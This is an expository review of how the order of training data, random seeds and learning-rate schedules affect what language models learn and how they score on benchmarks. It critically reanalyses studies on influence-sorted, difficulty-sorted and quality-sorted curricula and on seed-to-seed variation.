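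Qin and colleagues measured the swings by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in out-of-distribution accuracy between consecutive saved versions. A run that alternates between 20% and 60% has an average change of 40 percentage points, while one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 saved versions averages less than one. Runs with little movement ended near 0% or 100% when the training data were varied enough. In the unstable runs, the final accuracy depended partly on when training ended, so a single measurement at the end can make two similar runs look as if they had learned different rules.

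The training data strongly influenced which rule the models learned. Besides forming questions, the models had to copy some statements unchanged, and these could include a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". None of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule when the data had no such statements, but most did when all the copied statements were of this kind. Mixing the two kinds made more runs unstable, and even 1% of statements without an interrupting clause made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely.

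The results also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than five, models were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. Between five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Seeds, including any effect of order, therefore mattered most when the data clearly favoured neither memorisation nor one general rule.

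*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds that model size changes how accuracy varies across seeds. When 90% of the relevant data favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% out-of-distribution accuracy. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Averaging over seeds would hide this split, and a single run could show either result.

The follow-up to the bracket experiment also examined 79 question-forming models trained by Qin and colleagues' procedure. It searched the first three layers of each model for a head that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question began, in at least 80% of ordinary examples. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did, and about 67% of all 79. The head is therefore informative,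 but assuming that every model was hierarchical would have been right almost as often as assuming it only of those with the head. Removing the head's attention pattern changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so here too the head helped predict which rule a model followed but wasn't needed to carry it out.

Changing the training data can also shift which bracket rule a model learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a theoretical result that Bayesian learning favours, among solutions with equal loss, those that tolerate more changes to the weights. They estimated how each training example affects this tolerance for the two rules, then changed how much the examples counted in training. The examples with the largest effects were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in count. Retraining on the altered data changed the proportion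 of models that learned each rule, although both rules could still reach perfect training loss. Because the experiment changed how much examples counted, it isn't an order-only comparison. But it suggests that, in such a comparison, placing the almost nested and almost equal strings early or late should affect the rule more than moving other strings.

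## Small language models trained on text sorted by influence

The bracket and question experiments used artificial data that two known rules could explain. Nobody can list the candidate rules for ordinary text, so researchers usually judge a data order by the trained model's benchmark scores. Many such comparisons come from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. Entrants often sorted the text from easy to hard by human standards, for example by putting speech to children before encyclopaedia articles. *Level Up* (2026) reports that several kinds of curriculum failed to beat the challenge's baseline. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) also reports no consistent benefit from hand-made orders, but a substantial effect from orders derived from a model's own training.

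In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) built orders of the second kind and reported gains of more than 10 percentage points over random order. They also tested whether models with larger spikes in training loss did worse on benchmarks and found no sign of this.

### Scoring a document by its gradient

In the two-batch calculation, a small step on batch A changed the loss on batch B by about −ηg_A·g_B. The influence score applies the same idea to single documents. It estimates how much a small step on one document would lower the average loss on all of them:

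influence of z = g_z · ḡ,

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on document z and ḡ is the average gradient over the training set. In early trials this score was biased against long documents, so Schoenegger and colleagues scaled every gradient to length 1. The score is then the average cosine between a document's gradient and the gradients of all the documents.

Suppose a model has two weights and four training documents, with scaled gradients A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (0, −1). The average gradient is (0.6, 0.1), so the scores are 0.60 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.44 for C and −0.10 for D. A step on A helps with most of the data, while a step on D slightly raises the average loss. Sorting by rising influence gives D, C, B, A.

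A document with a high score is therefore typical, and one with a low score is an outlier. A typical document can still have a high loss, so the score doesn't quite measure difficulty.

To get the scores, the researchers first trained a model on the text in random order and saved it after each of ten epochs. They used only the gradients for the input embeddings, though these also depend on the layers above. The scores from each saved version determine the order for the corresponding epoch of a new run. However, these scores describe the first model, and the new model may have quite different gradients by the same epoch. Scoring took about 44 GPU-hours on average, almost five times as many as training one model.

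### Which of the 14 orders change only the order

Schoenegger and colleagues compared 14 orders of the training data on three datasets with two architectures, training one model for each combination, 84 in total. The RoBERTa models (126 million parameters) learned to fill in hidden words, and the Llama models (97 million) learned to predict the next one. All started from random weights and trained on at most 100 million words, usually ten passes over 10 million.

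| Order | Number of orders | Content of each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | Every document, reshuffled |
| Rising or falling influence | 2 | Every document |
| The same, shuffled within groups of 1,000 | 2 | Every document |
| The same, with scores also blended across epochs | 2 | Every document |
| Alternating tenths of high and low influence | 1 | Every document |
| Rising lexical diversity or word rarity | 2 | Every document |
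| Most influential half | 1 | Half the documents, repeated to fill the epoch |
| Staggered by influence, rising or falling | 2 | About a tenth of the documents, with repeats |
| Staggered by source | 1 | One of five kinds of text, for two epochs each |

Only the ten orders that show every document in every epoch come close to an order-only comparison. Keeping the most influential half changes what the model trains on, so any gain may come from the choice of documents. Testing this needs a control like the one in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), which includes a run on the same selected documents in shuffled order. The staggered orders concentrate a document's appearances in one part of training, and random sampling makes some documents appear more often than others.

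Sorting can also change when each kind of text appears, a problem that *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports for larger models. Here the influence orders that covered the full dataset kept the mixture of sources close to that of random order throughout an epoch, so the mixture is unlikely to explain their gains. The mixture changed greatly when the researchers kept only the most influential half. On the BabyLM 2024 data, speech to children then made up over 90% of the examples, compared with 54% of the documents and 28% of the words in the full dataset. Those documents are short and numerous, and the score gives each document equal weight, so text that resembles them scores higher.

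The ten full-coverage orders still don't allow a strict comparison, because the paper doesn't establish that the runs shared their starting weights, and sorting changes which documents share a batch. But the researchers did remove one source of variation. RoBERTa trains on text with different words hidden in each epoch, and their program chose those words using only the document and the epoch number, so a document in its third epoch had the same words hidden whatever the order.

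### Benchmark scores

The table compares random order with order of rising influence, which uses influence scores blended across epochs and shuffling within groups of 1,000. The second dataset has an equal number of words from each of five kinds of text, and the third also cuts or joins the text into documents of exactly 100 words. The table reports average accuracy over tasks that include grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

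| Dataset | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, sorted | Llama, random | Llama, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 2024 | 0.466 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.554 |
| Balanced sources | 0.512 | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.566 |
| Balanced, 100-word documents | 0.492 | 0.532 | 0.523 | 0.527 |

On the BabyLM 2024 data, the sorted RoBERTa gained 8.7 points and the sorted Llama gained 1.3. Other orders did better on that dataset. Keeping the most influential half raised RoBERTa's score to 0.590, the largest gain in the study, and the hand-made order by source raised it to 0.583. Sorting by lexical diversity, which needs no gradients, gave 0.575, so a large gain on this dataset did not require the influence score.

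In 54 of the sorted runs across both architectures, the model trained on every document in every epoch. Of these, 48 beat the random-order run, one matched it to three decimals and five did worse, all by less than two points. RoBERTa did worse only with word rarity on the balanced data and with alternating tenths on the 100-word documents. Llama did worse only on the 100-word documents, with lexical diversity, word rarity and one of the blended influence orders. Among the other runs, the staggered influence orders failed most clearly, lowering Llama's score by 3.1 to 5.0 points on every dataset. Staggering by source also lowered Llama's score on two of the three datasets, and keeping the most influential half lowered it on the 100-word documents.

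RoBERTa's large gains may come more from a weak baseline than from good orders. BLiMP, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy, so guessing scores 0.5. When trained on the BabyLM 2024 data, the random-order RoBERTa scored 0.462 and the sorted one 0.675. The RoBERTa runs form two clusters, with 22 runs between 0.66 and 0.70, 19 between 0.46 and 0.58, and one in between. All three random-order runs are in the lower cluster. It looks as if each RoBERTa run learned either a fair amount of grammar or very little, and most sorted runs on the first two datasets learned a fair amount.

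One possible reason is that training was very short. Ten million words make 100,000 documents of 100 words, or about 49 batches of 2,048, so a whole run on the third dataset has fewer than 500 steps. All 14 RoBERTa runs on that dataset are in the lower cluster. Sorting may have helped RoBERTa start learning sooner on the other two datasets, in which case a longer run in random order might catch up. Training a few random-order models for longer would test this guess and take little compute.

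The averages are also little affected by a large drop on one task, which requires keeping track of objects described in a text. When RoBERTa was trained on the BabyLM 2024 data, its accuracy on this task fell from 0.409 in random order to 0.148 with sorting. Sorting probably didn't destroy a skill. All 19 RoBERTa runs in the lower BLiMP cluster scored between 0.40 and 0.42 on the task, so 0.41 may be what a model gets from some default way of answering. The effect on the average is small because the average seems to run over individual tasks, many of them in BLiMP.

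Each combination was trained only once, so the size of ordinary seed-to-seed variation is unknown. The published p-values don't measure it, because without repeated training runs they must come from comparing scores within the benchmarks. The random-order run is also the baseline for all 13 other orders on its dataset and architecture, so if it scored five points low by chance, all 13 gains would be five points too high. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), a later study of shuffled and staged text, uses eight seeds for each setup. Repeated runs would have been especially valuable here for the RoBERTa baselines.

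Even if the gains are real, they may come from how documents are grouped into batches rather than from the order of the batches. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting helps by putting similar documents in the same batch, which happens whether influence rises or falls, and neither direction consistently beat the other. LeDoux's fixed orders for modular addition raised the same question, and the same experiment would answer it here, by forming batches from sorted text and then presenting them in random order.

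### Why the running loss follows the text

The RoBERTa model with the best average score in the study, 0.592, had more severe spikes in its running loss than several lower-scoring models, including the one trained in random order. In ordinary training, every batch is a random sample, so a sudden rise in loss suggests that the last few steps damaged the model. With sorted text, the loss can jump just because the next batch contains different material.

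The earlier example of easy and hard halves showed this effect for a single pass. Over repeated passes, it produces regular spikes in the running loss. Suppose a model has stopped changing, and its loss is 4 on the less influential half of the documents and 2 on the rest. If the documents are sorted by rising influence, the running loss doubles from 2 to 4 whenever a new epoch begins.

Models keep changing during training, which can make the spikes larger. A long run of similar batches may shift the weights towards that kind of text and raise the loss on the next kind. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect something similar, since sorting makes each batch less diverse. Such a spike reflects a real change in the model, though perhaps a brief one. Scoring the model on the same documents before and after the spike would separate this effect from that of the change in text.

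The researchers evaluated every model on a shared sample of BabyLM text, so this loss, unlike the running loss, doesn't depend on which text the model had reached in the training order. Ten of the 84 models ended training with a higher evaluation loss than they started with. One was a RoBERTa trained in a staggered order, and nine were Llamas. Schoenegger and colleagues interpreted the rise as a sign of divergence, meaning that training had broken down.

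Overfitting seems at least as likely for the Llamas. They trained without dropout and predicted the same words in every epoch, whereas RoBERTa had 10% dropout and different words hidden in each epoch. Two of the nine were random-order baselines, so the rise in loss didn't require sorted text. One of them scored 0.658 on BLiMP, which would be odd for a model whose training had collapsed. An overfitted model can become overconfident about particular words, which raises its loss, and still rank a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. This explanation assumes that the first evaluation came after some training, because an untrained model with a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.9, and overfitting would seldom push the loss that high.

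A higher evaluation loss didn't always go with a lower score. The Llama trained on the BabyLM 2024 data sorted by lexical diversity was among the nine, but it scored 3.1 points higher than with random order.

### Loss spikes and benchmark gains

To compare spikes across all the models, Schoenegger and colleagues used the *loss ratio*, which is the loss at one step divided by the lowest loss at any earlier step:

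r(s) = ℓ(s) / min ℓ(s′), over all steps s′ before s.

If the loss has fallen to 3.0 and then rises to 3.6, the ratio is 1.2. While the loss keeps reaching new lows, the ratio stays below 1. The unchanging model above has a ratio of about 1 on randomly ordered text and 2 on sorted text, so on sorted text the ratio measures differences between documents as well as instability.

Li, Zhang and He (2021) introduced the loss ratio in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma* for ordinary language-model training, where larger spikes did accompany worse results. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model twice, the second time with batches eight times as large and a learning rate four times as high. The highest loss ratio rose from 2.10 to 5.65, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 57.3% to 55.1%. The new settings could have caused both changes, so the larger spikes may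 not have lowered the accuracy.

For models trained on the sorted text, Schoenegger and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a model's loss ratio and its gain over random order. The correlation would be negative if loss spikes were a bad sign, but it was positive in all three cases, at 0.177 on the BabyLM 2024 data, 0.197 on the balanced data and 0.096 on the 100-word documents.

With 28 models per dataset, these figures are imprecise. A rough 95% interval around 0.177 runs from −0.2 to 0.5, and a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.37 in either direction to be significant. Failing to find a negative correlation in one dataset is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If the models count as independent, averaging the three results narrows the interval to about −0.1 to 0.4, which makes a strong negative relationship unlikely in this set of runs.

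Each correlation also pools the two architectures, which could hide a relationship within either. RoBERTa gained far more than Llama, largely because its baselines were so low, and the two have different training tasks and may have different typical loss ratios. If larger spikes went with lower scores within each architecture, but the RoBERTa models had larger spikes overall, the pooled correlation could still be near zero or positive. Separate correlations for each architecture would avoid this problem. They also wouldn't depend on the baselines, because subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the ranking.

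Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that loss curves appear less informative about downstream performance when the text is sorted than when it is in random order. Their experiment can't support this comparison because only six of the 84 models were trained on text in random order, one for each combination of dataset and architecture. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a spiky loss curve is not a reason to discard a run on sorted text.

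It also leaves open whether the level of the loss, rather than the size of its spikes, predicts benchmark scores. If the RoBERTa runs in the lower BLiMP cluster really learned little, their full training loss probably stayed high too, and would then have correctly predicted their low scores. The researchers have released their datasets and models, so someone could measure the finished models' loss on the same training text, with dropout off and the same words hidden, and check whether models with lower loss have higher benchmark scores. Prediction would be harder within the upper cluster, where the losses may differ very little.

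## Language models pretrained on text sorted by difficulty or quality

When Schoenegger and colleagues trained models on influence-sorted text, they usually used each document about ten times. Larger language models are trained on most of their text only once, so sorting that text determines the only point in training when each part of it can change the weights.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on the Pile. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the samples. Models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters trained on 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders. A model with 1 billion parameters trained in random order and in one sorted order. The paper describes repeated runs only for the two smallest sizes.

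Each sorted order ranks the samples by a score, from low to high:

- *Age of acquisition* is the average age at which people learn the words in the sample.
- *Word frequency* is the average of how common the words are, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Verb variation* is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

Putting rare words first can still order text from easy to hard, because the samples with low scores are often code, tables or markup, which language models predict well. These samples score low partly because the scoring software gives 0 to some words missing from its lists. All three scores correlated with the models' loss on a sample, at 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition. The sorted runs therefore ended on text with a high loss, which inflates the end of their running loss curves.

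After 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders had similar losses. On the way to 300 billion, the loss in random order fell and then rose again. The paper plots these losses, but its text doesn't specify whether they were measured on training data or unseen data. The distinction matters a great deal for the sorted runs, but hardly at all for a single pass in random order, where a lasting rise means that the model got worse.

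Elgaar and Amiri also plot average accuracy on eight benchmarks, which cover the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), everyday physics (PiQA), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge), school science (SciQ and the two parts of ARC) and logic (LogiQA). Elgaar and Amiri don't claim that sorting raised accuracy in general. Their only table of accuracies covers a few grammar tasks from BLiMP, which they chose because results differed between orders. The table compares random order with sorting by verb variation on two of these tasks. One tests questions in which a word such as "what" replaces the object, and the other tests where phrases such as "at most two" can appear.

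| Parameters | "What" questions, random | "What" questions, sorted | "At most", random | "At most", sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 31.4% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 47.4% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 71.5% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 77.6% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

On average, sorting raised accuracy by 9 points on the first task and lowered it by 13 on the second. Some of this is probably noise. With randomly ordered data, the 410-million-parameter model scored almost ten points lower on "at most" than the 160-million-parameter model, which suggests that single runs can differ by that much on one task. At 410 million parameters, sorting made little difference on either task.

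### Gradient noise scale and singular entropy

Elgaar and Amiri tracked two measurements that might explain how order affects training. The *gradient noise scale* compares how much the gradients of different examples vary with the size of their average:

B = tr(Σ) / |G|²,

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the average squared distance of the individual gradients from it. Suppose two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (2, 0), with a squared length of 4, and each gradient lies at a squared distance of 2 from it, so B is 0.5. If the gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), the squared distances are 9, and B is 9. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the batch size, so in the second case a batch needs nine random examples before the noise is no larger than the signal.

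In models with 14 to 70 million parameters, random order often had a higher noise scale than the sorted orders, especially late in training. In models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the differences were smaller and inconsistent.

The sorted runs may have had lower noise because of the text used to measure it, rather than because the models differed. Elgaar and Amiri estimated the noise scale from 32 batches of 32 examples, but don't specify where these came from. If they came from the part of the sorted text that a model had reached, the gradients would vary less because neighbouring samples are alike. This effect appears in the paper's formula for mixed text, where the variance includes a term for the distance between the average gradients of easy and hard text. The term disappears when a batch contains only one kind. Measuring every model on the same random text would show whether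 the models themselves differ.

*Singular entropy* describes the output head, the table of weights that turns a model's internal values into a score for each token. Such a table stretches its input by different amounts along a set of independent directions, and its *singular values* σ₁ to σ_r are those amounts. With p_i for each value's share of their sum, the singular entropy is

H = Σ p_i log(r p_i).

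The measure is 0 when all the singular values are equal and log r when only one of them is above zero. For singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.45 out of a possible 1.39. A high value means that a few directions dominate, unlike LeDoux's spectral entropy, which is high when power is spread evenly.

Small models must score tens of thousands of tokens from few internal values, which limits the predictions they can express. Elgaar and Amiri rely on earlier work by Godey and colleagues, who linked a late concentration of the output head to small models getting worse during long training. Singular entropy, a measure of this concentration, rose sharply late in training for models of up to 160 million parameters trained in random order, at about the time their loss got worse. It stayed lower in the sorted runs and did not jump late in training. The orders barely differed at 410 million parameters,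 and they differed less at 1 billion than at sizes up to 160 million.

In a third analysis, Elgaar and Amiri used 14 statistics of the weights to divide the training of the 14-million-parameter models into five phases. Models trained on all four orders went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Five phases are a coarse description, though, and models in the same phase could still have learned different rules.

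### The reversed order

Elgaar and Amiri also trained the 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order reversed. Its average accuracy on the eight benchmarks was lower than in the original direction for most of training, and the late advantage from sorting disappeared. Singular entropy rose earlier and higher than in the original direction but still ended well below that of random order. Judged by singular entropy, the reversed run should have been much better than the random one, but its accuracy showed little or no sign of this. Singular entropy may still detect the late decline of small models in random order, but here it didn't track accuracy across orders.

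Sorting also changes when a model sees each source, so the reversed run's lower accuracy doesn't show that models should learn easy text first. The frequency order puts more GitHub code and Stack Exchange questions early, more medical abstracts near the middle and more web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from source, and suggest sorting within each source instead. In the verb-variation order, markup, lists and code score lowest. The reversed run trained on these last, just before it was tested on English questions, and this alone could have lowered its accuracy.

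Their results don't establish whether held-out loss ranked the four orders the same way the benchmarks did. For the small models trained in random order, loss and singular entropy both got worse late in training, so both measures indicate that something went wrong. Checking whether the rankings match for the sorted orders would require each finished model's loss on the same sample of text, along with its average benchmark score.

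### Less weight for the text that comes last

A falling learning rate weakens the effect of text that comes late in training. The total step size of a run is the sum of the learning rates of all its steps. The last tenth of the text gets 10% of that total if the learning rate is constant, and a smaller share if the rate falls.

If the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, it averages 50% of the peak over the whole run, 95% over the first tenth and 5% over the last tenth. The first tenth accounts for 19% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth for 1%. Sorting the text from worst to best therefore gives the best tenth an average learning rate one nineteenth of that for the worst tenth.

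A text's influence depends on the step size when the model trains on it and on how much later steps overwrite its effect. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) looks for the best place to put high-quality text by measuring a finished model's loss on its own training data and plotting it against when each part appeared. In a test that put the same high-quality text into different tenths of training, validation loss was lowest when the text went where this curve was lowest. When the learning rate drops in sudden steps, the curve's lowest point can come well before the end of training.

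### Sorting by quality under three learning-rate schedules

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested how learning rate decay interacts with data order. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text, sorted by a quality score in rising or falling order. A classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to good sources, such as popular explanations on Reddit.

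The experiments used three learning-rate schedules with the same peak. One stays constant after a short warm-up. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) also stays constant for most of the run, then falls almost to zero over roughly the last 15% to 20%. The cosine schedule falls throughout, slowly at the start and end. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Its second column gives the result of the calculation above for each schedule.

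| Schedule | Step size spent on the last tenth | Random order | Rising quality | Falling quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 47.80% | 49.37% | 45.79% |
| WSD | about 2% | 50.56% | 50.34% | not reported |
| Cosine | about 0.2% | 49.13% | 49.73% | 47.63% |

With a constant learning rate, sorting the text by rising quality also gave a much lower validation loss than random order. With WSD, this advantage mostly disappeared, and it shrank further when the decay was longer or ended at a lower learning rate. With the cosine schedule, random order gave the lower loss. These losses fit the explanation that learning-rate decay wastes the high-quality text at the end of training.

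Under the cosine schedule, random order gave the lower validation loss, but rising quality scored 0.6 points higher on the benchmarks. That difference in accuracy is too small to be strong evidence, since the paper reports no repeated runs. Under WSD, random order had the higher benchmark average, but only because of ARC-Challenge, one of the eight benchmarks. The model trained on data of rising quality answered ten fewer ARC-Challenge questions correctly, out of what seems to have been 299 (the scores are all multiples of 1/299). Without ARC-Challenge, the average would favour rising quality by 0.2 points.

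The gain of 1.57 points under the constant rate is more convincing, but all of it comes from the two parts of ARC, which consist of school science questions. On the other six benchmarks together, rising quality did slightly worse than random order. Explanations written for a general audience may simply be good preparation for science questions.

Across their experiments, Luo and colleagues found a strong correlation between validation loss and average accuracy. When they sorted the data by a different quality score and trained under WSD, the model ended with a higher validation loss than with random order and a lower benchmark average (48.88% against 50.56%). So in these experiments the loss ranked orders correctly when the accuracy gap was large, but was unreliable for gaps of half a point, where the benchmarks are unreliable too.

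### Which unseen text the loss is measured on

In these experiments, Luo and colleagues measured validation loss on 100,000 unseen documents with the highest quality scores, rather than on a sample from the full range of scores in the training text. The validation set therefore resembles the text at the end of a run in rising order of quality and at the start of a run in falling order. They suggest that this shift away from the validation text is why validation loss rose during training in falling order.

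The paper includes a simple model in which the effect of the choice can be calculated. The model has two weights, and the best value for both is 0. Each training point pulls the weights towards itself. Its first coordinate is between 0 and 1, with better points closer to 0, and its second is random noise between −1 and 1. With a suitable decay, the weights end up close to the average of the points seen during the decay phase.

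If a million points are sorted by rising quality and the decay phase covers the last 100,000, their first coordinates run from 0.1 down to 0, so the first weight ends near 0.05. That leaves a squared error of 0.0025, and the noise adds almost nothing. If the decay phase covers only the last 10,000, the first weight ends near 0.005, which leaves a squared error of 0.000025, and the noise adds about 0.000033. The shorter decay averages out less noise, but its total error is about a fortieth as large. In random order, the first weight ends near 0.5 on average under any schedule that runs long enough for the starting weight not to matter, because 0.5 is the average first coordinate of all the points.

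The model is built on the assumption that better text pulls the weights in the right direction, so it can't be evidence that real text does. If the test points were drawn from the whole training set, the best value for the first weight would be 0.5. Random order would then give the lowest held-out loss, and the closer the run in rising order came to its real target, the higher its held-out loss would be. Sorting by quality is meant to bring the language model closer to the good text than to the average text, and held-out loss on average text penalises that. Luo and colleagues don't report loss on unseen text of average quality, so whether this reversal happens in real language models is an open question.

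### A schedule for each order

Removing the learning-rate decay does not solve the problem. Under a constant rate, rising quality order reached 49.37%, still below the 50.56% that random order reached under WSD. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) shows how much decay helps in ordinary training. A model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter when its learning rate fell to zero than after 200 when the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak.

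Luo and colleagues therefore tuned the schedule for each order. Random order did best when the learning rate fell almost to zero, and rising quality did best when it fell to about a third of its peak. With each order at its best setting, rising quality scored higher. They also tried keeping the learning rate constant and then averaging the weights of the last six saved versions of the model, which reduces noise without shrinking the steps. This gave 50.95% for rising quality and 49.94% for random order. The result for rising quality is only 0.39 points above that of the best standard recipe, random order under WSD.

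The gain was larger in another experiment, where good text was scarce. The models trained first on 29 billion tokens of less carefully filtered text, then on 5 billion tokens of better text. With random order under WSD, accuracy was 47.49%. Sorting the text within each stage, and using a constant learning rate with averaging, raised it to 48.69%. Adding a moderate decay brought the gain to 1.68 points. These comparisons change the schedule as well as the order, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

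*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another model. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score, 38.10, when the learning rate stayed high until that point. Under a cosine schedule, the same change scored slightly lower than keeping the mixture constant. The experiment was a single set of four runs, and it changed which text the model trained on as well as when. Still, it suggests that the interaction with the learning rate schedule isn't limited to one classifier or one set of web pages.

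### Easy-to-hard orders at a constant rate

If learning-rate decay were the main reason curricula disappoint, curricula should do well at a constant learning rate. *Beyond Random Sampling* offers a test because its models trained at a fixed rate of 0.0002, although Luo and colleagues list it among the studies with cosine schedules. In the experiments that changed only the order, models with 500 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. One run used random order, and six sorted the data from easy to hard, each using a different difficulty score.

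Five of the six sorted runs were ahead of random order until about 4 billion tokens. By the end, the sorted runs had mostly converged with it or were slightly ahead. Sorting by lexical diversity did best, with a highest average on eight benchmarks that was 1.8% above that of random order and was reached in 18% fewer steps. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the same benchmark scores were used to pick the best of the six orders and the point in training when it scored highest.

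A constant learning rate thus wasn't enough to make sorting clearly better. The results probably differed from those of the quality experiments because of the text that came last. Hard text can be rich or garbled, and a high learning rate at the end helps only if the last text is worth learning from. The run sorted by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, fits this explanation. It was strong early but got noticeably worse later in training, and the researchers suspect that the samples with the highest perplexity were noisy.

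*Beyond Random Sampling* can't show whether held-out loss ranks the data orders the same way benchmarks do, because it reports benchmark accuracy instead of loss. It cites earlier work to argue that loss often correlates only weakly with performance on other tasks, but doesn't test this on its own runs, which would have been a good opportunity to do so.

### Mathematical problems in both directions

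In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ascending and descending order for each of ten scores, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for three epochs on the same 20,000 mathematical problems with worked answers. They then tested each model on unseen problems of the same kind and on four other sets of problems.

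The better sorting direction depended on the measure used to sort the problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the Llama model scored 62.5% after training in random order. When the researchers sorted by the number of reasoning steps, it scored 60.4% with short solutions first and 70.9% with long ones first. When they sorted by the model's uncertainty about each next token, it scored 70.1% starting with the problems it was most certain about and 56.8% starting with those it was least certain about.

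Each test had only 512 problems, so the difference between two accuracies near 65% has a standard error of about three points. Ten sorting scores, two directions, three models and five tests give 300 results, and some large gaps among them would appear by chance. Some of the numbers also need checking, because the Mistral model's results for two different sorting scores, both in rising order, are identical to the second decimal on all five tests.

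Jia and colleagues conclude from plots of training loss that sorting problems by the model's success rate, or by how much its success varies, changes how well the model finally fits the data. But the plots cover only 100 training steps. At no more than 128 problems per step on their eight-GPU machine, the model had seen at most 12,800 of the 20,000 problems. A run that started with easy problems had not yet reached the hardest ones, so its lower loss may reflect only the problems it had seen.

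They also measured validation loss every 25 steps but didn't compare it across orders. They used it only to choose which saved version of each model to test. The tested models may therefore have trained for different lengths of time, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Accuracy on unseen problems similar to those in the training data is the closest available substitute for held-out loss, and it did not always rank the orders the same way as the other tests. The Llama model scored 54.5% on these problems when trained on short solutions first, compared with 59.6% when trained in random order. But on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 21.9% with short solutions first and 18.6% with random order.

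## Repeated training runs that differ by random shuffles

Most models train on text or images in random order, and people judge them on ordinary benchmarks. Under these conditions, repeated runs are usually about equally good, and the choice of test questions can account for much of the gap between their scores.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs for each of the five smallest language models in Pythia, the family that Elgaar and Amiri used. Including the originals, there are ten runs at each size (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), all trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile with the same settings.

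Each seed changed both the starting weights and the shuffle. It also changed the training sequences, because the program shuffled whole documents before joining them and cutting the result into pieces of 2,049 tokens. The spread between these runs therefore reflects everything the seed changed, not only the order of the data.

### Similar scores from different answers

At each size, the ten runs had similar accuracy on eight benchmarks, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters. ARC-Easy, LAMBADA, PiQA and SciQ are better evidence of stability than the other four benchmarks, on which models of every size scored about as well as guessing.

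The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa between each run and the original settled at around 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, c is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. Two models with the same score could therefore give different answers to three questions in eight. Agreement was higher early on, at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps. The researchers suspect that the models all began with the same wrong default answer.

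Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' activations. The amount of information the classifiers could extract followed nearly the same course in every run, as did the speed at which the representations changed between saved versions. But these measures describe one run at a time, so two runs could match on both and still encode the information differently.

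### Two failed runs with visible loss spikes

The researchers called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. They were also the only runs with spikes in their training loss, so one could have identified exactly the failed runs from the training curves. On sorted text, by contrast, Schoenegger and colleagues found no link between spikes and poor scores.

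Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases, a method that Elgaar and Amiri later applied to sorted text. The two failed runs departed from the usual sequence of phases long before their accuracy fell. But this didn't provide a practical early warning, because predicting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

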